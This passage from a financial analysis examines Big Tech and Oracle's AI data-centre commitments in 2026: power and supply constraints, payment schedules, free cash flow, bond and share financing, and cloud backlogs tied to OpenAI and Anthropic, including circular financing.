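Microsoft had about 6 GW in operation in early 2026 and had added 1 GW in one quarter, according to Galileo Research (2026), an unsigned compilation of company figures. If that is right, the five companies' commitments could provide six to ten times what Microsoft was running. Foxconn's chairman cited figures for the world's computing load of about 68 GW for 2024 and 174 GW for 2030 (董, *鸿海董事长：每1GW Vera Rubin数据中心，资本开支高达470亿美元*).

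The commitments look less extraordinary beside forecasts for the whole industry. Bernstein expects the United States alone to add about 18 GW of data-centre capacity in 2026 and 26 GW in 2027. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the country will complete 183 GW by 2032. Even if the five companies built all their capacity in the United States, which they won't, their commitments would cover a fifth to a third of the 183 GW. The rest would have to come from new contracts or other companies' money.

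Van Nieuwerburgh's figures also imply that 1 GW, running continuously, uses as much electricity as about 850,000 average American households, so 35 to 60 GW would match 30 million to 51 million households. American power stations produce an average of roughly 500 GW over a year, and the new data centres would need 7% to 12% of that at full power. They won't always run at full power, and at the 71% utilisation that Epoch assumes, the share would be about 5% to 9%.

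The country could produce that much electricity given time. It is harder to get hundreds of megawatts to a particular site in the year its servers arrive.

### What can delay a data centre

Among the large American sites that Epoch tracked in 2025, the time from the start of construction to 1 GW ranged from 1 to 3.6 years, including projections for unfinished sites. The main causes of delay differ between the site and the equipment.

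**Grid connections.** A utility may need to build new lines and substations before it can supply a large data centre. In November 2025 two newly built data centres in Santa Clara, California, stood empty because the city's utility couldn't yet supply them. Around the same time, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company had chips in stock that it couldn't plug in, because it was short of buildings with power.

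**Turbines and transformers.** A company can avoid waiting for the grid by building its own gas power plant. *AI Infrastructure's Next Phase* (Vincent, 2026) reported on "energy-first" projects in October. But building a plant often means waiting for equipment instead. GE Vernova, one of the few makers of large gas turbines, said in December 2025 that it had sold out through 2028, and large transformers often take two years or more to arrive. Epoch notes that on-site generation would probably also make the site more expensive.

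The shortages of packaging and memory that held back Intel's shipments could delay AI servers too. The Big Tech companies' long-term supply agreements should protect them from the worst of this, but they could still face delays if new factories open late.

Data centres and the factories that supply them need many electricians and other specialists. In 2023 TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, postponed production at its first Arizona factory from 2024 to 2025 because it couldn't find enough skilled workers to install the equipment.

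In September 2025 Google withdrew plans for a large data centre in Indianapolis after residents and city councillors objected. Local opposition like this usually stops a project before construction, so the company loses time but not a finished building.

Power is probably the most serious of these for the American sites. Bernstein expects problems with electricity supply and policy to delay some American capacity, and thinks companies may put more equipment overseas. It cites OpenAI's plans with the data-centre company Firmus in Australia, Singapore, Indonesia and Malaysia.

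Delays have had only a small effect on total spending so far. Late deliveries led Microsoft to lower its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion, or about 3%. But a delay can be expensive for a single site. If $26.8 billion of servers have a useful life of six years, leaving them in a warehouse for six months wastes about $2.2 billion of their value.

### What the capacity is for

None of the five companies publishes how it divides its computing capacity among training AI models, running them for users (called inference) and ordinary cloud work such as storing files and hosting websites. The split also changes from day to day, because many AI servers can do both training and inference. OpenAI's own chip, Jalapeno, is an exception because it is designed mainly for inference.

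A single training run would use only a small part of the new capacity. In late 2025 Epoch projected that the largest run two years later could need the equivalent of 2.5 million of Nvidia's older H100 chips. That is half the planned capacity of Microsoft's Fairwater site, which Epoch expected to cost more than $100 billion. A run of that size would probably use a little over 1 GW, so seven companies could each do one at the same time and use less than 10 GW.

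That leaves out the many smaller experiments that developers run before and after the largest training run, so training as a whole will take a larger share. Still, if the companies fill 35 to 60 GW, most of it will probably go to inference and cloud work. The capacity they need will therefore depend mainly on how much people and businesses use AI.

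## When do the payments fall due, and where will the cash come from?

About a fifth of the $3.2 trillion falls due within a year. Most of that is for purchases, because rent starts slowly and then runs for decades. Sean gives the schedules for Alphabet, Meta and Amazon at the end of September, and Microsoft's annual report covers its position in June (in billions of dollars):

| Purchases | Total | Due first | Due later |
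| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alphabet | 924.4 | 213.4 by September 2027 | 711.0 |
| Meta | 454.5 | 45.9 in the last quarter of 2026, then 121.4 in 2027 | 287.3 |
| Amazon (property and equipment) | 159.6 | 14.0 in the last quarter of 2026, then 63.9 in 2027 | 81.8 |
| Microsoft | 228.6 | about 199 by June 2027 | about 30 |

Together the four companies must pay roughly $630 billion over about 12 months, a third of what they have on order. This estimate spreads Meta's and Amazon's 2027 payments evenly over the year and adds about $22 billion for Amazon's energy, content and software contracts.

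The actual bills will be higher because the companies keep placing orders. In March Meta had $47.7 billion due in 2027, and by September it had $121.4 billion. Amazon's equipment payments peak in 2027 and then run at $25 billion to $29 billion a year until 2030, but those figures cover only what it has already ordered. Its equipment contracts for 2027 come to less than a third of the $220 billion it is spending in 2026, and it expects to spend more in 2027.

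### How much falls after 2030

Amazon is the only one of the five with a detailed schedule that runs past 2030. Its *Commitments and Contingencies* note for December 2025 shows that $61.7 billion of the $96.4 billion committed to leases that had not yet started, or 64%, falls due after 2030. The share was 42% for energy, content and software. Almost none of its equipment orders run that long.

If those shares still held in September, about $147 billion of Amazon's $419 billion is due after 2030, most of it rent. The same proportion of the $3.2 trillion total would be about $1.1 trillion. But the other companies' schedules differ from Amazon's. Nearly all of Microsoft's purchases are due by the middle of 2027, while some of Meta's leases start as late as 2036 and could run into the 2060s.

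The five companies' $1.3 trillion in rent, spread over 20 years, comes to $65 billion a year between them, so it will be easier to pay than it sounds. They will need the most cash between now and about 2031, when Alphabet expects to have paid for most of its supply agreements.

### The cash coming in

The table below compares each company's purchases due soon with its operating cash flow, capex plan and savings. Some of the figures for Meta, Microsoft and Amazon come from older annual accounts, so Meta's and Microsoft's operating cash flows are probably higher now.

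| | Purchases due soon | Cash from operations | Capex plan for 2026 | Cash and securities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alphabet | $213bn in 12 months | $180bn (year to September 2026) | $195–205bn | $242bn (June 2026) |
| Amazon | $78bn of equipment in 15 months | $168bn (year to September 2026) | $220bn | about $123bn (December 2025) |
| Meta | $167bn in 15 months | $116bn (2025) | up to $145bn | $82bn (December 2025) |
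| Microsoft | about $199bn in 12 months | $136bn (year to June 2025) | $170bn | $95bn (June 2025) |

The purchases overlap with capex, so adding the two columns would count many servers twice.

Alphabet's savings are less liquid than they look. Its marketable securities rose by $90 billion in the first half of 2026, although it bought only about $10 billion more than it sold, according to its June accounts. Much of the rest probably comes from its stake in SpaceX, one of the two main sources of its investment gains in that period. Alphabet would owe tax if it sold those shares, and selling a large block quickly would push the price down.

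### Which companies have had negative free cash flow

Reports on free cash flow seem to contradict each other because some cover a single quarter and others cover 12 months. Free cash flow varies with the seasons (Amazon takes in much of its cash around Christmas), so a 12-month figure is usually a better guide to a company's finances, but it is slower to show a change.

| Company | Period | Free cash flow |
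| --- | --- | --- |
| Alphabet | Second quarter of 2026 | nearly −$6bn |
| Alphabet | Third quarter of 2026 | −$9.1bn |
| Alphabet | 12 months to September 2026 | +$19.7bn |
| Amazon | 12 months to March 2026 | +$1.2bn |
| Amazon | 12 months to June 2026 | −$7.6bn |
| Amazon | 12 months to September 2026 | −$42.4bn |

Alphabet's second quarter was its first with negative free cash flow in nearly two decades, according to The Next Web. Free cash flow over 12 months is still positive, as Rijo reports, because the last quarter of 2025 was strong, but that quarter will soon drop out of the 12-month figure. To meet its capex plan for 2026, Alphabet has to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion between October and December. If its operations bring in about $52 billion, as they did a year earlier, free cash flow for the quarter will be between minus $11 billion and minus $21 billion, and the 12-month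 figure will also be negative.

Amazon's free cash flow has declined faster. In its first-quarter results, Amazon (2026) still reported a small positive figure for the previous 12 months. The 12-month figure had turned negative by June, according to Amazon's *Net sales increased 20% year-over-year* (2026), and in its third-quarter results Amazon (2026) reported the $42.4 billion outflow. The change between the June and third-quarter figures means that free cash flow in the third quarter alone was $34.8 billion lower than a year earlier.

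Meta's free cash flow fell 91% in the second quarter but was still positive. By the end of October, IT之家 listed Meta and Alphabet among the companies whose free cash flow had turned negative. Oracle's turned negative first. Microsoft is the only one of the five whose free cash flow neither report describes as negative.

### Profit without cash

Alphabet made a profit of $26.5 billion in the third quarter and still had negative free cash flow. Rijo's figures show how it got from one to the other:

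| Third quarter of 2026 | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Net profit | $26.5bn |
| Add depreciation | $8.4bn |
| Add pay in the form of shares | $8.6bn |
| Add losses on investments | $9.0bn |
| Add deferred tax and other items | $7.2bn |
| Subtract cash tied up in the business | −$17.4bn |
| Cash from operations | $42.3bn |
| Subtract capex | −$51.4bn |
| Free cash flow | −$9.1bn |

Depreciation, share-based pay and investment losses reduce profit without using cash in the quarter, so accountants add them back. The items in the $17.4 billion reduced cash. They included a $3.9 billion increase in what customers owed and a $3.2 billion increase in inventory. A year earlier, they had added $3.8 billion to cash. This swing is the main reason cash from operations fell 13% while operating profit rose 30%.

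Capex makes the biggest difference between profit and cash flow, as in the example of the $600 million server order. Alphabet paid $51.4 billion for buildings and equipment but deducted only $8.4 billion of depreciation from profit.

In the second quarter, Alphabet's net profit of $112 billion included a pre-tax gain of $99 billion on shares it owns in other companies, mainly SpaceX and an unnamed private company. Amazon's profit of $62.6 billion that quarter included $53.4 billion of other income, mostly from its investment in Anthropic. Neither company can pay for servers with these gains unless it sells the shares or borrows against them.

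Operating profit excludes those gains. Meta (2026) reported an operating profit of $18.8 billion for the second quarter, down 8% from a year earlier, because costs grew 55% while revenue grew 28%. Meta was still very profitable, but its profit was shrinking and it had hardly any free cash flow.

### How Alphabet raised money in 2026

Alphabet's accounts for the first half of 2026 give a complete picture of where its cash came from and where it went:

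| Cash in | | Cash out | |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operations | $84.9bn | Capex | $80.6bn |
| New debt | $56.2bn | Acquisitions | $33.7bn |
| Common stock | $30.5bn | Stakes in private companies (net) | $20.4bn |
| Convertible preferred stock | $19.1bn | Payments linked to employees' shares | $12.1bn |
| Sale of stakes in subsidiaries | $3.8bn | Securities (net) | $9.8bn |
| | | Debt repayments | $5.3bn |
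| | | Dividends | $5.2bn |
| | | Other | $2.2bn |
| | | Added to cash | $25.2bn |
| Total | $194.4bn | Total | $194.4bn |

Alphabet's operations brought in slightly more cash than it spent on capex in those six months, so it did not strictly have to borrow to build data centres. Money from investors covered other things, including the $29.5 billion purchase of Wiz, a cybersecurity company, and left Alphabet with more cash for future bills. Alphabet did have to borrow for data centres in the third quarter, when capex exceeded cash from operations by $9.1 billion.

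A bond is a loan that a company splits into pieces and sells to investors, who can trade them. In the first half Alphabet sold $20.0 billion of bonds in dollars and $31.8 billion in pounds, euros, yen, Swiss francs and Canadian dollars. One of its listed bonds pays 6.125% and isn't due until 2126. Alphabet's interest bill rose from $0.3 billion in the second quarter of 2025 to $1.3 billion a year later, which is still only about 3% of its operating profit. Another $100 billion of debt at 5% would add $5 billion a year in interest, compared with operating profit running at about $160 billion a year.

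**Common stock.** In June Alphabet sold $20.5 billion of new shares to the public and $10 billion to Berkshire Hathaway, the investment group that Warren Buffett built. Alphabet never has to repay this money, but existing shareholders now own a slightly smaller part of the company. The roughly 86 million new shares were only 0.7% of the total.

Alphabet raised $19 billion by selling convertible preferred stock, which pays a dividend of 6.25% a year and must later convert into common stock. Alphabet will pay about $1.2 billion a year in dividends until the conversion. It also spent $1 billion on options that limit how much the conversion dilutes other shareholders.

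Dina (2026), in *Alphabet raises record $85B in equity for AI infrastructure*, called the June sale the largest stock offering ever. Alphabet had received only $49.6 billion by the end of that month. The $85 billion apparently also includes a programme to sell up to $40 billion of shares gradually at the market price, under which Alphabet had not yet sold any.

Alphabet intends to use that programme mainly to pay the tax due when its employees receive shares. These payments are large, and free cash flow excludes them because accountants classify them as financing. A company that pays its staff partly in shares therefore has somewhat less cash to spare than its free cash flow suggests.

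**Share buybacks.** Companies often use spare cash to buy their own shares, which returns money to the shareholders who sell. Alphabet spent $28.3 billion on buybacks in the first half of 2025 and nothing in the first nine months of 2026. Stopping them was probably the easiest way to find money, because it adds no debt and shareholders have no right to a buyback. But Alphabet can't cut its buybacks any further. Amazon had no buybacks to stop in 2025, and it pays no dividend that it could cut instead.

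In the third quarter Alphabet raised another $28.7 billion from bonds and $12.4 billion from shares, bringing its nine-month total to about $147 billion. That is far more than it needed to cover negative free cash flow. The simplest explanation is that it was preparing for 2027, when it expects capex to rise significantly. *Alphabet postQ* (Kataria, 2026) also expected free cash flow to stay under pressure.

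### Can the bond market supply enough?

Most of the third-quarter borrowing probably came from a single sale in August. Alphabet sold $25 billion of bonds and received about $115 billion in orders, but had to pay higher yields than before, according to Dina's *Alphabet raises $25bn in bonds to fund its AI build-out* (2026). Alphabet also said it would now sell bonds in the United States twice a year. In early November it turned to Europe for another €6 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Alphabet taps European debt markets for a €6 billion bond sale* (2026), which relied on a post on X.

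The $115 billion overstates demand somewhat, because investors often ask for more bonds than they want when they expect to receive only part of their order. Still, Alphabet had no trouble finding lenders. An extra quarter of a percentage point on $25 billion costs $62.5 million a year, which hardly matters to a company of its size. Higher yields matter more to weaker companies borrowing from the same investors.

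The earlier table puts the combined cash from operations of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at about $600 billion. If that grew by 20% and the four spent $1 trillion on capex in 2027, as Fitzgerald thinks likely, they would be roughly $280 billion short. That would be nearly a fifth of the roughly $1.5 trillion of bonds sold in 2024 by American companies with investment-grade ratings, meaning those that rating agencies consider fairly safe.

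The true gap may well be smaller, since two of the cash figures are old and some of the capex is finance leases, which require little cash upfront. The companies can also draw on their savings. But the calculation leaves out dividends and acquisitions, and it covers only one year. The market could probably lend this much to companies with such strong credit, but it may not be able to do so every year at the same interest rate, because many funds limit how much they hold in any one company. Those limits may be one reason Alphabet borrowed in six currencies.

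### Money from suppliers and customers

A company can also delay its payments through supplier financing or collect money early through customer prepayments. IT之家 reports that Oracle plans to do both.

Suppose Oracle buys $6 billion of servers. If it pays on delivery, its free cash flow falls by $6 billion that year. With supplier financing, the seller might let it pay $2 billion a year for three years, plus interest. By the time those payments fall due, customers are already paying to use the servers. Oracle still owes the full amount, so the arrangement is effectively a loan.

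This kind of borrowing can also make free cash flow look stronger. If the arrangement counts as a loan, accountants generally treat the instalments as debt repayments rather than capex, so they may never reduce free cash flow.

Customers can also pay in advance. One might pay Oracle $3 billion now for computing capacity that it will use over four years. The payment immediately raises Oracle's cash from operations and helps it buy the servers. Oracle doesn't have to pay interest, though it has probably offered a lower price in return. But it then has to run the servers for four years without receiving any more cash for them. A company that relies on prepayments therefore has to keep signing new customers to maintain its cash flow.

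### Oracle's plan

Oracle needs these methods more than the others do. In late 2025 it had over $100 billion of debt and a BBB credit rating from S&P, two steps above the "junk" grades that many investors avoid. In February 2026 it announced plans to raise $45 billion to $50 billion that year by selling bonds and shares.

At an investor day on 28 October, Oracle's finance chief, Hilary Maxson, said the company's free cash flow would turn positive in the second half of its 2028 financial year and exceed $30 billion the year after, according to Reuters' *Oracle expects to turn cash flow positive* (2026). Oracle's financial year ends in May, so that half begins in December 2027. Capital spending is due to peak in the 2027 and 2028 financial years and then decline, according to a Chinese report on the event, 东方财富网's *甲骨文指引2028财年下半年自由现金流转正 股价涨超10%* (2026).

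Maxson also said Oracle would fund its growth from its own cash starting in fiscal 2029 and raise no more than $20 billion of additional capital until 2030. APA's *Oracle beruhigt Anleger mit Cashflow-Prognose* (2026), an Austrian news agency report, adds that Oracle expects revenue of more than $225 billion in fiscal 2030, nearly four times its revenue in the year to May 2025.

Oracle's shares, which had lost about a third of their value during 2026, rose 14% on the news (Dina, 2026, *Oracle shares jump as it targets $30B in free cash flow*). Amazon reported its results the next day, and its shares fell 7% in after-hours trading. D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, attributed the fall partly to worries about how fast Amazon was using up cash. Investors seem to want an end date for the spending, but Amazon's sales had also disappointed them,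 so the difference between the two reactions can't be put down to spending alone.

Oracle could keep to its $20 billion limit and still add heavily to what it has to pay each year. The limit presumably doesn't cover what landlords borrow to build the data centres that Oracle will rent, which could be a lot, since about $320 billion of leases have yet to begin. It may not cover supplier financing either.

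Even so, the plan is plausible. Signed contracts cover much of Oracle's expected revenue, and customers who supply their own chips reduce its capex. But the plan works only if Oracle opens its data centres on time and its largest customers pay. OpenAI, one of the most important of those customers, depends on outside investors for cash.

### Who could pay from existing business?

The answer depends on whether the companies keep expanding. If they stopped placing orders and paid only for what they have already contracted, **Amazon** could most easily cover its payments. In 2027 it owes $63.9 billion for equipment, perhaps $10 billion under other purchase contracts, and some new rent, while its operations generate $168 billion in cash a year. Amazon's free cash flow is negative because it chooses to spend far more than its long-term contracts require. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors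 that the company can fund its plans.

**Alphabet** could manage too, but with much less to spare. Its purchases due within 12 months total $213 billion, about $34 billion more than its operations bring in a year, and its savings could cover the difference. Paying the other $711 billion evenly from then until the end of 2031 would take about $167 billion a year, slightly less than its operations bring in now. Most of that cash comes from established businesses. Google Services, the division that includes Search and YouTube, made $39.2 billion of Alphabet's $40.6 billion operating profit in the third quarter.

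**Microsoft** can probably pay without much difficulty, though it is harder to judge because it discloses less about its orders. About $199 billion is due by June 2027, well above the $136 billion its operations brought in two years earlier. But its cash flow has presumably grown since, it may be able to cancel some open orders, and it had only $46 billion of long-term debt in June.

**Meta** has less cash to spare. Its purchases due in 2027 already exceed the $116 billion in cash its operations generated in 2025, and it has $355.7 billion of leases that haven't started yet. Advertising could pay these bills without a new AI business if it keeps growing at anything like its recent rate. In a bad year for advertising, Meta would have to borrow or spend its savings.

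**Oracle** can't pay for its commitments from its existing business. They are more than six times its revenue in the year to May 2025, and it expects to need outside funding for more than another year before its new data centres cover their own costs.

None of the five could keep expanding at the current pace on these terms. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta are already spending more on capex this year than their operations generate in cash, and all three plan to keep investing heavily. They will need either much more revenue from AI or lenders willing to wait for it.

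## Whose demand is the capacity being built for?

The companies are building partly for themselves and partly for cloud customers, of which OpenAI and Anthropic are by far the most important. Those two account for roughly 40% to 45% of the future revenue that Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Google have under contract.

### Own use and rented capacity

None of the five companies publishes how much of its capacity it uses itself. Oracle rents out nearly all of what it builds, while Meta uses nearly all of its own. Amazon builds mainly for its cloud customers. Microsoft rents out capacity through its cloud service, Azure, and also runs Copilot, its own AI assistant.

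Alphabet's capacity is the hardest to divide between its own services and its cloud customers. In the third quarter of 2026, its services brought in $96.3 billion, including $63.35 billion from search and related products, while its cloud division brought in $30.71 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Cloud was therefore 24% of revenue, but it probably uses a much larger share of the new servers, because a search advertisement earns far more per unit of computing than a rented chip does. Alphabet's own uses include the AI answers in search and the Gemini app, which has 1 billion users.

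Training Gemini serves both Google's own products and its cloud customers, who pay to use the model. The research firm SemiAnalysis points out that Google Cloud's reported profit margins leave out the cost of training at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The split between divisions in Alphabet's accounts is therefore a poor guide to who uses the computers.

Meta earns nearly all of its revenue from advertising and has no large cloud business, so it has no large customer contracts to set against its $810 billion of commitments. The capacity has to pay for itself by making advertisements more effective, keeping people on Facebook and Instagram for longer, or supporting products that don't exist yet, but Meta doesn't depend on OpenAI or Anthropic paying their bills. Morales reports that Meta also plans to rent out some of its AI computing, though its share price fell when it announced the plan.

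### What customers have signed for

The other four report a backlog of contracted future revenue. Sean (2026), in *AWS vs Azure vs Google Cloud*, compiled the latest figures for three of them from their September reports. Oracle's comes from Moadel (2026), in *Oracle Surges 7% as AI Cloud Backlog Hits $664B*. For the year before, S&P Global (2025) gives the same three companies' figures, and a sceptical blog post, IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*, gives Oracle's. All figures are in billions of dollars:

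| | Autumn 2025 | Autumn 2026 | Timing of the latest figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 392 | 677 | 2.3 years on average |
| Oracle | 455 | 664 | — |
| Amazon Web Services | 200 | about 578 | 6.1 years left on average |
| Google Cloud | 155 | 560.8 | just over 55% due within 24 months |
| Total | 1,202 | about 2,480 | |

The total has doubled in a year. The four cloud companies in Bloomberg's count, which also includes Meta, have committed about $2.4 trillion to suppliers and landlords, almost exactly what customers have promised to pay them. The match is a coincidence, since some of the spending is for the companies' own services and some of the rent runs for decades. But it shows how much of the building programme depends on customers paying what they have promised.

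A backlog isn't cash, because most cloud customers pay as they use the service. The cloud company can't bill them until it has handed over working capacity. (Microsoft's figure is a partial exception. It covers all of the company's sales to businesses, including office software, and includes money that customers have already paid for services Microsoft still owes them.)

Late delivery can reduce a backlog as well as delay it. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $44.9 billion with Microsoft by June 2033, but it can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

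Google has particularly little time to add the capacity it needs to deliver what it has already sold. If 55% of its backlog falls due within two years, it will have to deliver about $154 billion of that backlog a year, compared with cloud revenue now running at about $123 billion a year.

### How much comes from OpenAI and Anthropic

Anthropic and OpenAI account for more than $1 trillion of the $2 trillion backlog at Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, according to a widely repeated estimate. The estimate comes from a May 2026 story by The Information, a technology news site, quoted at length in Parekh (2026), *Anthropic & OpemAI > half of $2 trillion in Cloud Co backlogs*. The story gave their share as over half in its opening summary but "around half" in the body. Later accounts mostly repeated the higher figure.

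A newer count makes it possible to update the estimate. By mid-November OpenAI had signed contracts for $730.4 billion of computing and Anthropic for $671.5 billion, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). Some of that will go to smaller suppliers such as CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips. The table below sets the contracts with the four large cloud companies against their backlogs, in billions of dollars:

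| | Backlog | Contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 677 | about 300 | 44% |
| Oracle | 664 | about 300 | 45% |
| Amazon Web Services | 578 | 248 | 43% |
| Google Cloud | 561 | 121–271 | 22–48% |
| Total | 2,480 | 970–1,120 | 39–45% |

Google's range is wide because its contract with Anthropic has two parts. Anthropic must spend at least $121.3 billion by July 2033. It also expects to use more of Google's AI chips between 2028 and 2031, at an estimated cost of $125 billion to $150 billion, but it leaves this out of its table of obligations. It is unclear whether Google includes this expected spending in its backlog. In May, The Information reported that Anthropic planned to spend about $200 billion with Google over five years, well above the minimum Anthropic later disclosed.

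So the amount is still roughly $1 trillion, but the share has probably fallen below half as other customers have signed more. The share may be even lower, because AIStockWire counts contracts at their full original value, including optional amounts, while a backlog shrinks as customers use what they bought.

The two developers' promises also differ in how firm they are. AIStockWire classes $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancellable. These include the minimum-spend deals with Google, Amazon and Microsoft, although Anthropic can end those if the supplier commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it. No public document gives the cancellation terms for $688 billion of OpenAI's contracts.

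### Can the two companies pay?

Anthropic's finances have been public since October 2026, when it filed to sell shares on the Nasdaq. According to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), the company's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter, up from $11.6 billion in the second and $1.4 billion a year earlier. It went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third.

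Anthropic mainly blamed the loss on two items. It spent $5.0 billion on computing rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity booked years ahead, and it recorded a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Without the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. For the first half of the year, it reported a net loss of $80.7 billion but an operating loss of $0.7 billion, so nearly all of the net loss came from outside its day-to-day business.

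The commitments are much larger than the losses. In its filing of 2 November, Anthropic reported $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Eight days later it raised the figure to $900.9 billion. About half of that is future payments on leases that hadn't started by the end of September. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) notes that $213.8 billion of the earlier total is conditional or can be terminated.

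Anthropic can easily pay for the first year of its compute commitments. It owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months to September 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), and it had $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments at the start of that period. After that it has to grow, because it expects to incur $451.6 billion of the $900.9 billion total by the end of 2030, an average of about $106 billion a year, and its revenue in the third quarter was running at $68 billion a year.

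In that quarter Anthropic spent 58% of its revenue on computing and infrastructure. To cover $106 billion a year at the same ratio, it would need about $183 billion of revenue, or 2.7 times the current rate. Its revenue grew 47% in the last quarter, and at that pace it could get there quite soon, but it would be in serious trouble if growth stalled.

OpenAI is much harder to judge because it doesn't publish accounts. The Information reported that OpenAI expected to spend about $45 billion on servers in 2026, up from about $17 billion in 2025, and about $180 billion in 2029 alone. OpenAI's signed contracts are worth 16 times its expected 2026 server spending. In projections that The Information examined in May, OpenAI and Anthropic both assumed that their revenue in 2029 would be 20 to 30 times what it was in 2025. Anthropic is ahead of that pace, but outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI is.

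OpenAI has raised enormous sums from investors, including $122 billion in a round that closed in March 2026. As long as it can keep doing so, it can pay for computing before revenue from its customers covers the cost.

### Circular financing

Several of the companies that sell computing to OpenAI and Anthropic also invest in them. Critics call this circular financing, because a supplier's investment can come back to it as revenue. Alphabet and Anthropic are a good example:

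1. Alphabet invests in Anthropic. It owned about 14% of the company before it announced in April 2026 that it would invest up to $40 billion more.
2. Anthropic agrees to spend at least $121.3 billion on Google's computing capacity. If it uses less than the minimum, it pays the difference.
3. Google adds the contract to its backlog and orders chips, servers and buildings to supply the capacity. Those orders become part of Alphabet's commitments.
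4. Google delivers the capacity. Anthropic pays with money from its customers and investors, and Google records the payments as revenue.
5. Anthropic's growth makes its shares more valuable, and Alphabet records a gain on its stake. Such gains, mostly on Anthropic, made up about $28.7 billion of Alphabet's $62.6 billion profit in the first quarter of 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc.

The loop can also inflate free cash flow. Suppose Alphabet invests $10 billion in Anthropic, which spends all of it on Google's cloud. The investment isn't subtracted from Alphabet's free cash flow, because investing in another company isn't capex, but the $10 billion Anthropic spends counts as cash from operations. Free cash flow therefore rises by $10 billion, before the cost of providing the service, even though Alphabet has only received its own money back.

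That would be damning if most of the money going round the loop came from investors, as it did until recently. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2025. Investors therefore had to cover at least half of that spending. By the third quarter of 2026, revenue exceeded computing and infrastructure costs by about $7 billion. Over the previous 12 months, more than 11,900 customers had each brought in $100,000 or more, and about 250 had each brought in over $10 million.

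The computing is real too, whereas in a sham the two companies would pass money back and forth without anybody needing the product. Google has to build working data centres before Anthropic owes it anything, and Anthropic's customers use the capacity every day.

The financing is more fragile than the demand. Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). If Anthropic's sales disappointed, it could lose access to that money when it needed it most. Alphabet would then have a weaker customer, a less valuable stake and possibly many unrented chips.

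Some of Anthropic's suppliers also lend to it. Broadcom, which helps Google make its AI chips, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes from Anthropic in place of cash for chip rent. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter. At that rate, $1 billion of unpaid rent would become $1.56 billion after five years. The arrangement lets Anthropic use the chips now and pay once it is larger, so both companies are betting on Anthropic's growth.

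Outsiders can trace only part of this demand. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings for 2026 and found 18 relationships in which a partner supplies, funds or hosts Anthropic. Both sides named each other in only four of them, and those four did not include Google's stake or its cloud contract. Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same notes differed by $15.7 billion.

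### Demand from other customers

Bob Evans, who writes about the cloud industry, thinks the worry about concentration is overdone. In *Hyperscaler Backlog Soars to $2.33 Trillion* (2026), he accepts that OpenAI or Anthropic could in theory fail but argues that critics ignore how many other customers each cloud company has. The figures give him some support, since the backlog without the two developers' contracts is at least $1.36 trillion, more than the four companies' entire backlog a year earlier.

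Cloud sales are also growing quickly. Amazon reported that revenue at Amazon Web Services rose 39% in the third quarter to $46.0 billion, its fastest growth in nearly five years. Google Cloud's revenue rose 103%, and Azure's rose 48%. All three companies said they were short of capacity or were receiving it late.

Anthropic's spending can't explain most of this growth. Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud together brought in about $28.6 billion more than in the same quarter of 2025. If Anthropic had paid its whole $9.9 billion computing bill to those two companies, and nothing a year earlier, it would account for about a third of the increase. OpenAI's spending at Amazon would add to that share, as would any Google sales of chips to a middleman that leases them to Anthropic. At least one financing vehicle has this arrangement.

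Losing one AI developer is also different from losing the demand for AI. If OpenAI failed while people still wanted chatbots and coding tools, its users would go to a rival, which would need more servers and might well take over OpenAI's. The cloud companies would lose some money and a lot of time. They would have a much bigger problem if customers everywhere decided that AI wasn't worth what it cost, because then nobody would want the spare capacity.

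### When a large customer pays late

A big customer can cause trouble without failing. Suppose a cloud company has a $75 billion backlog to deliver evenly over five years. One customer accounts for a third of it and owes $5 billion a year, while the others together owe $10 billion a year. Running the data centres costs $4 billion a year, and the company must also pay $40 billion for servers, with $15 billion due in each of the first two years and $10 billion in the third.

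Now suppose the large customer uses the capacity as planned but pays every bill two years late. The table shows the company's free cash flow in billions of dollars:

| Year | All customers pay on time | Running total | Large customer pays late | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −4 | −4 | −9 | −9 |
| 2 | −4 | −8 | −9 | −18 |
| 3 | +1 | −7 | +1 | −17 |
| 4 | +11 | +4 | +11 | −6 |
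| 5 | +11 | +15 | +11 | +5 |
| 6 | 0 | +15 | +5 | +10 |
| 7 | 0 | +15 | +5 | +15 |

The company makes $15 billion before interest with or without the delay, but the delay raises its peak debt from $8 billion to $18 billion. At 6% interest, the delay costs it about $3 billion, a fifth of what it expected to make. It still has to pay its suppliers on time, because the server contracts don't depend on whether its customers pay.

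The problem would barely show in profit at first. As long as the company expects to be paid, it can record the revenue when it provides the service, and the unpaid bills appear on its balance sheet as an asset. To see the problem, an investor would have to look at the cash flow or notice that customers owed $10 billion by the end of the second year.

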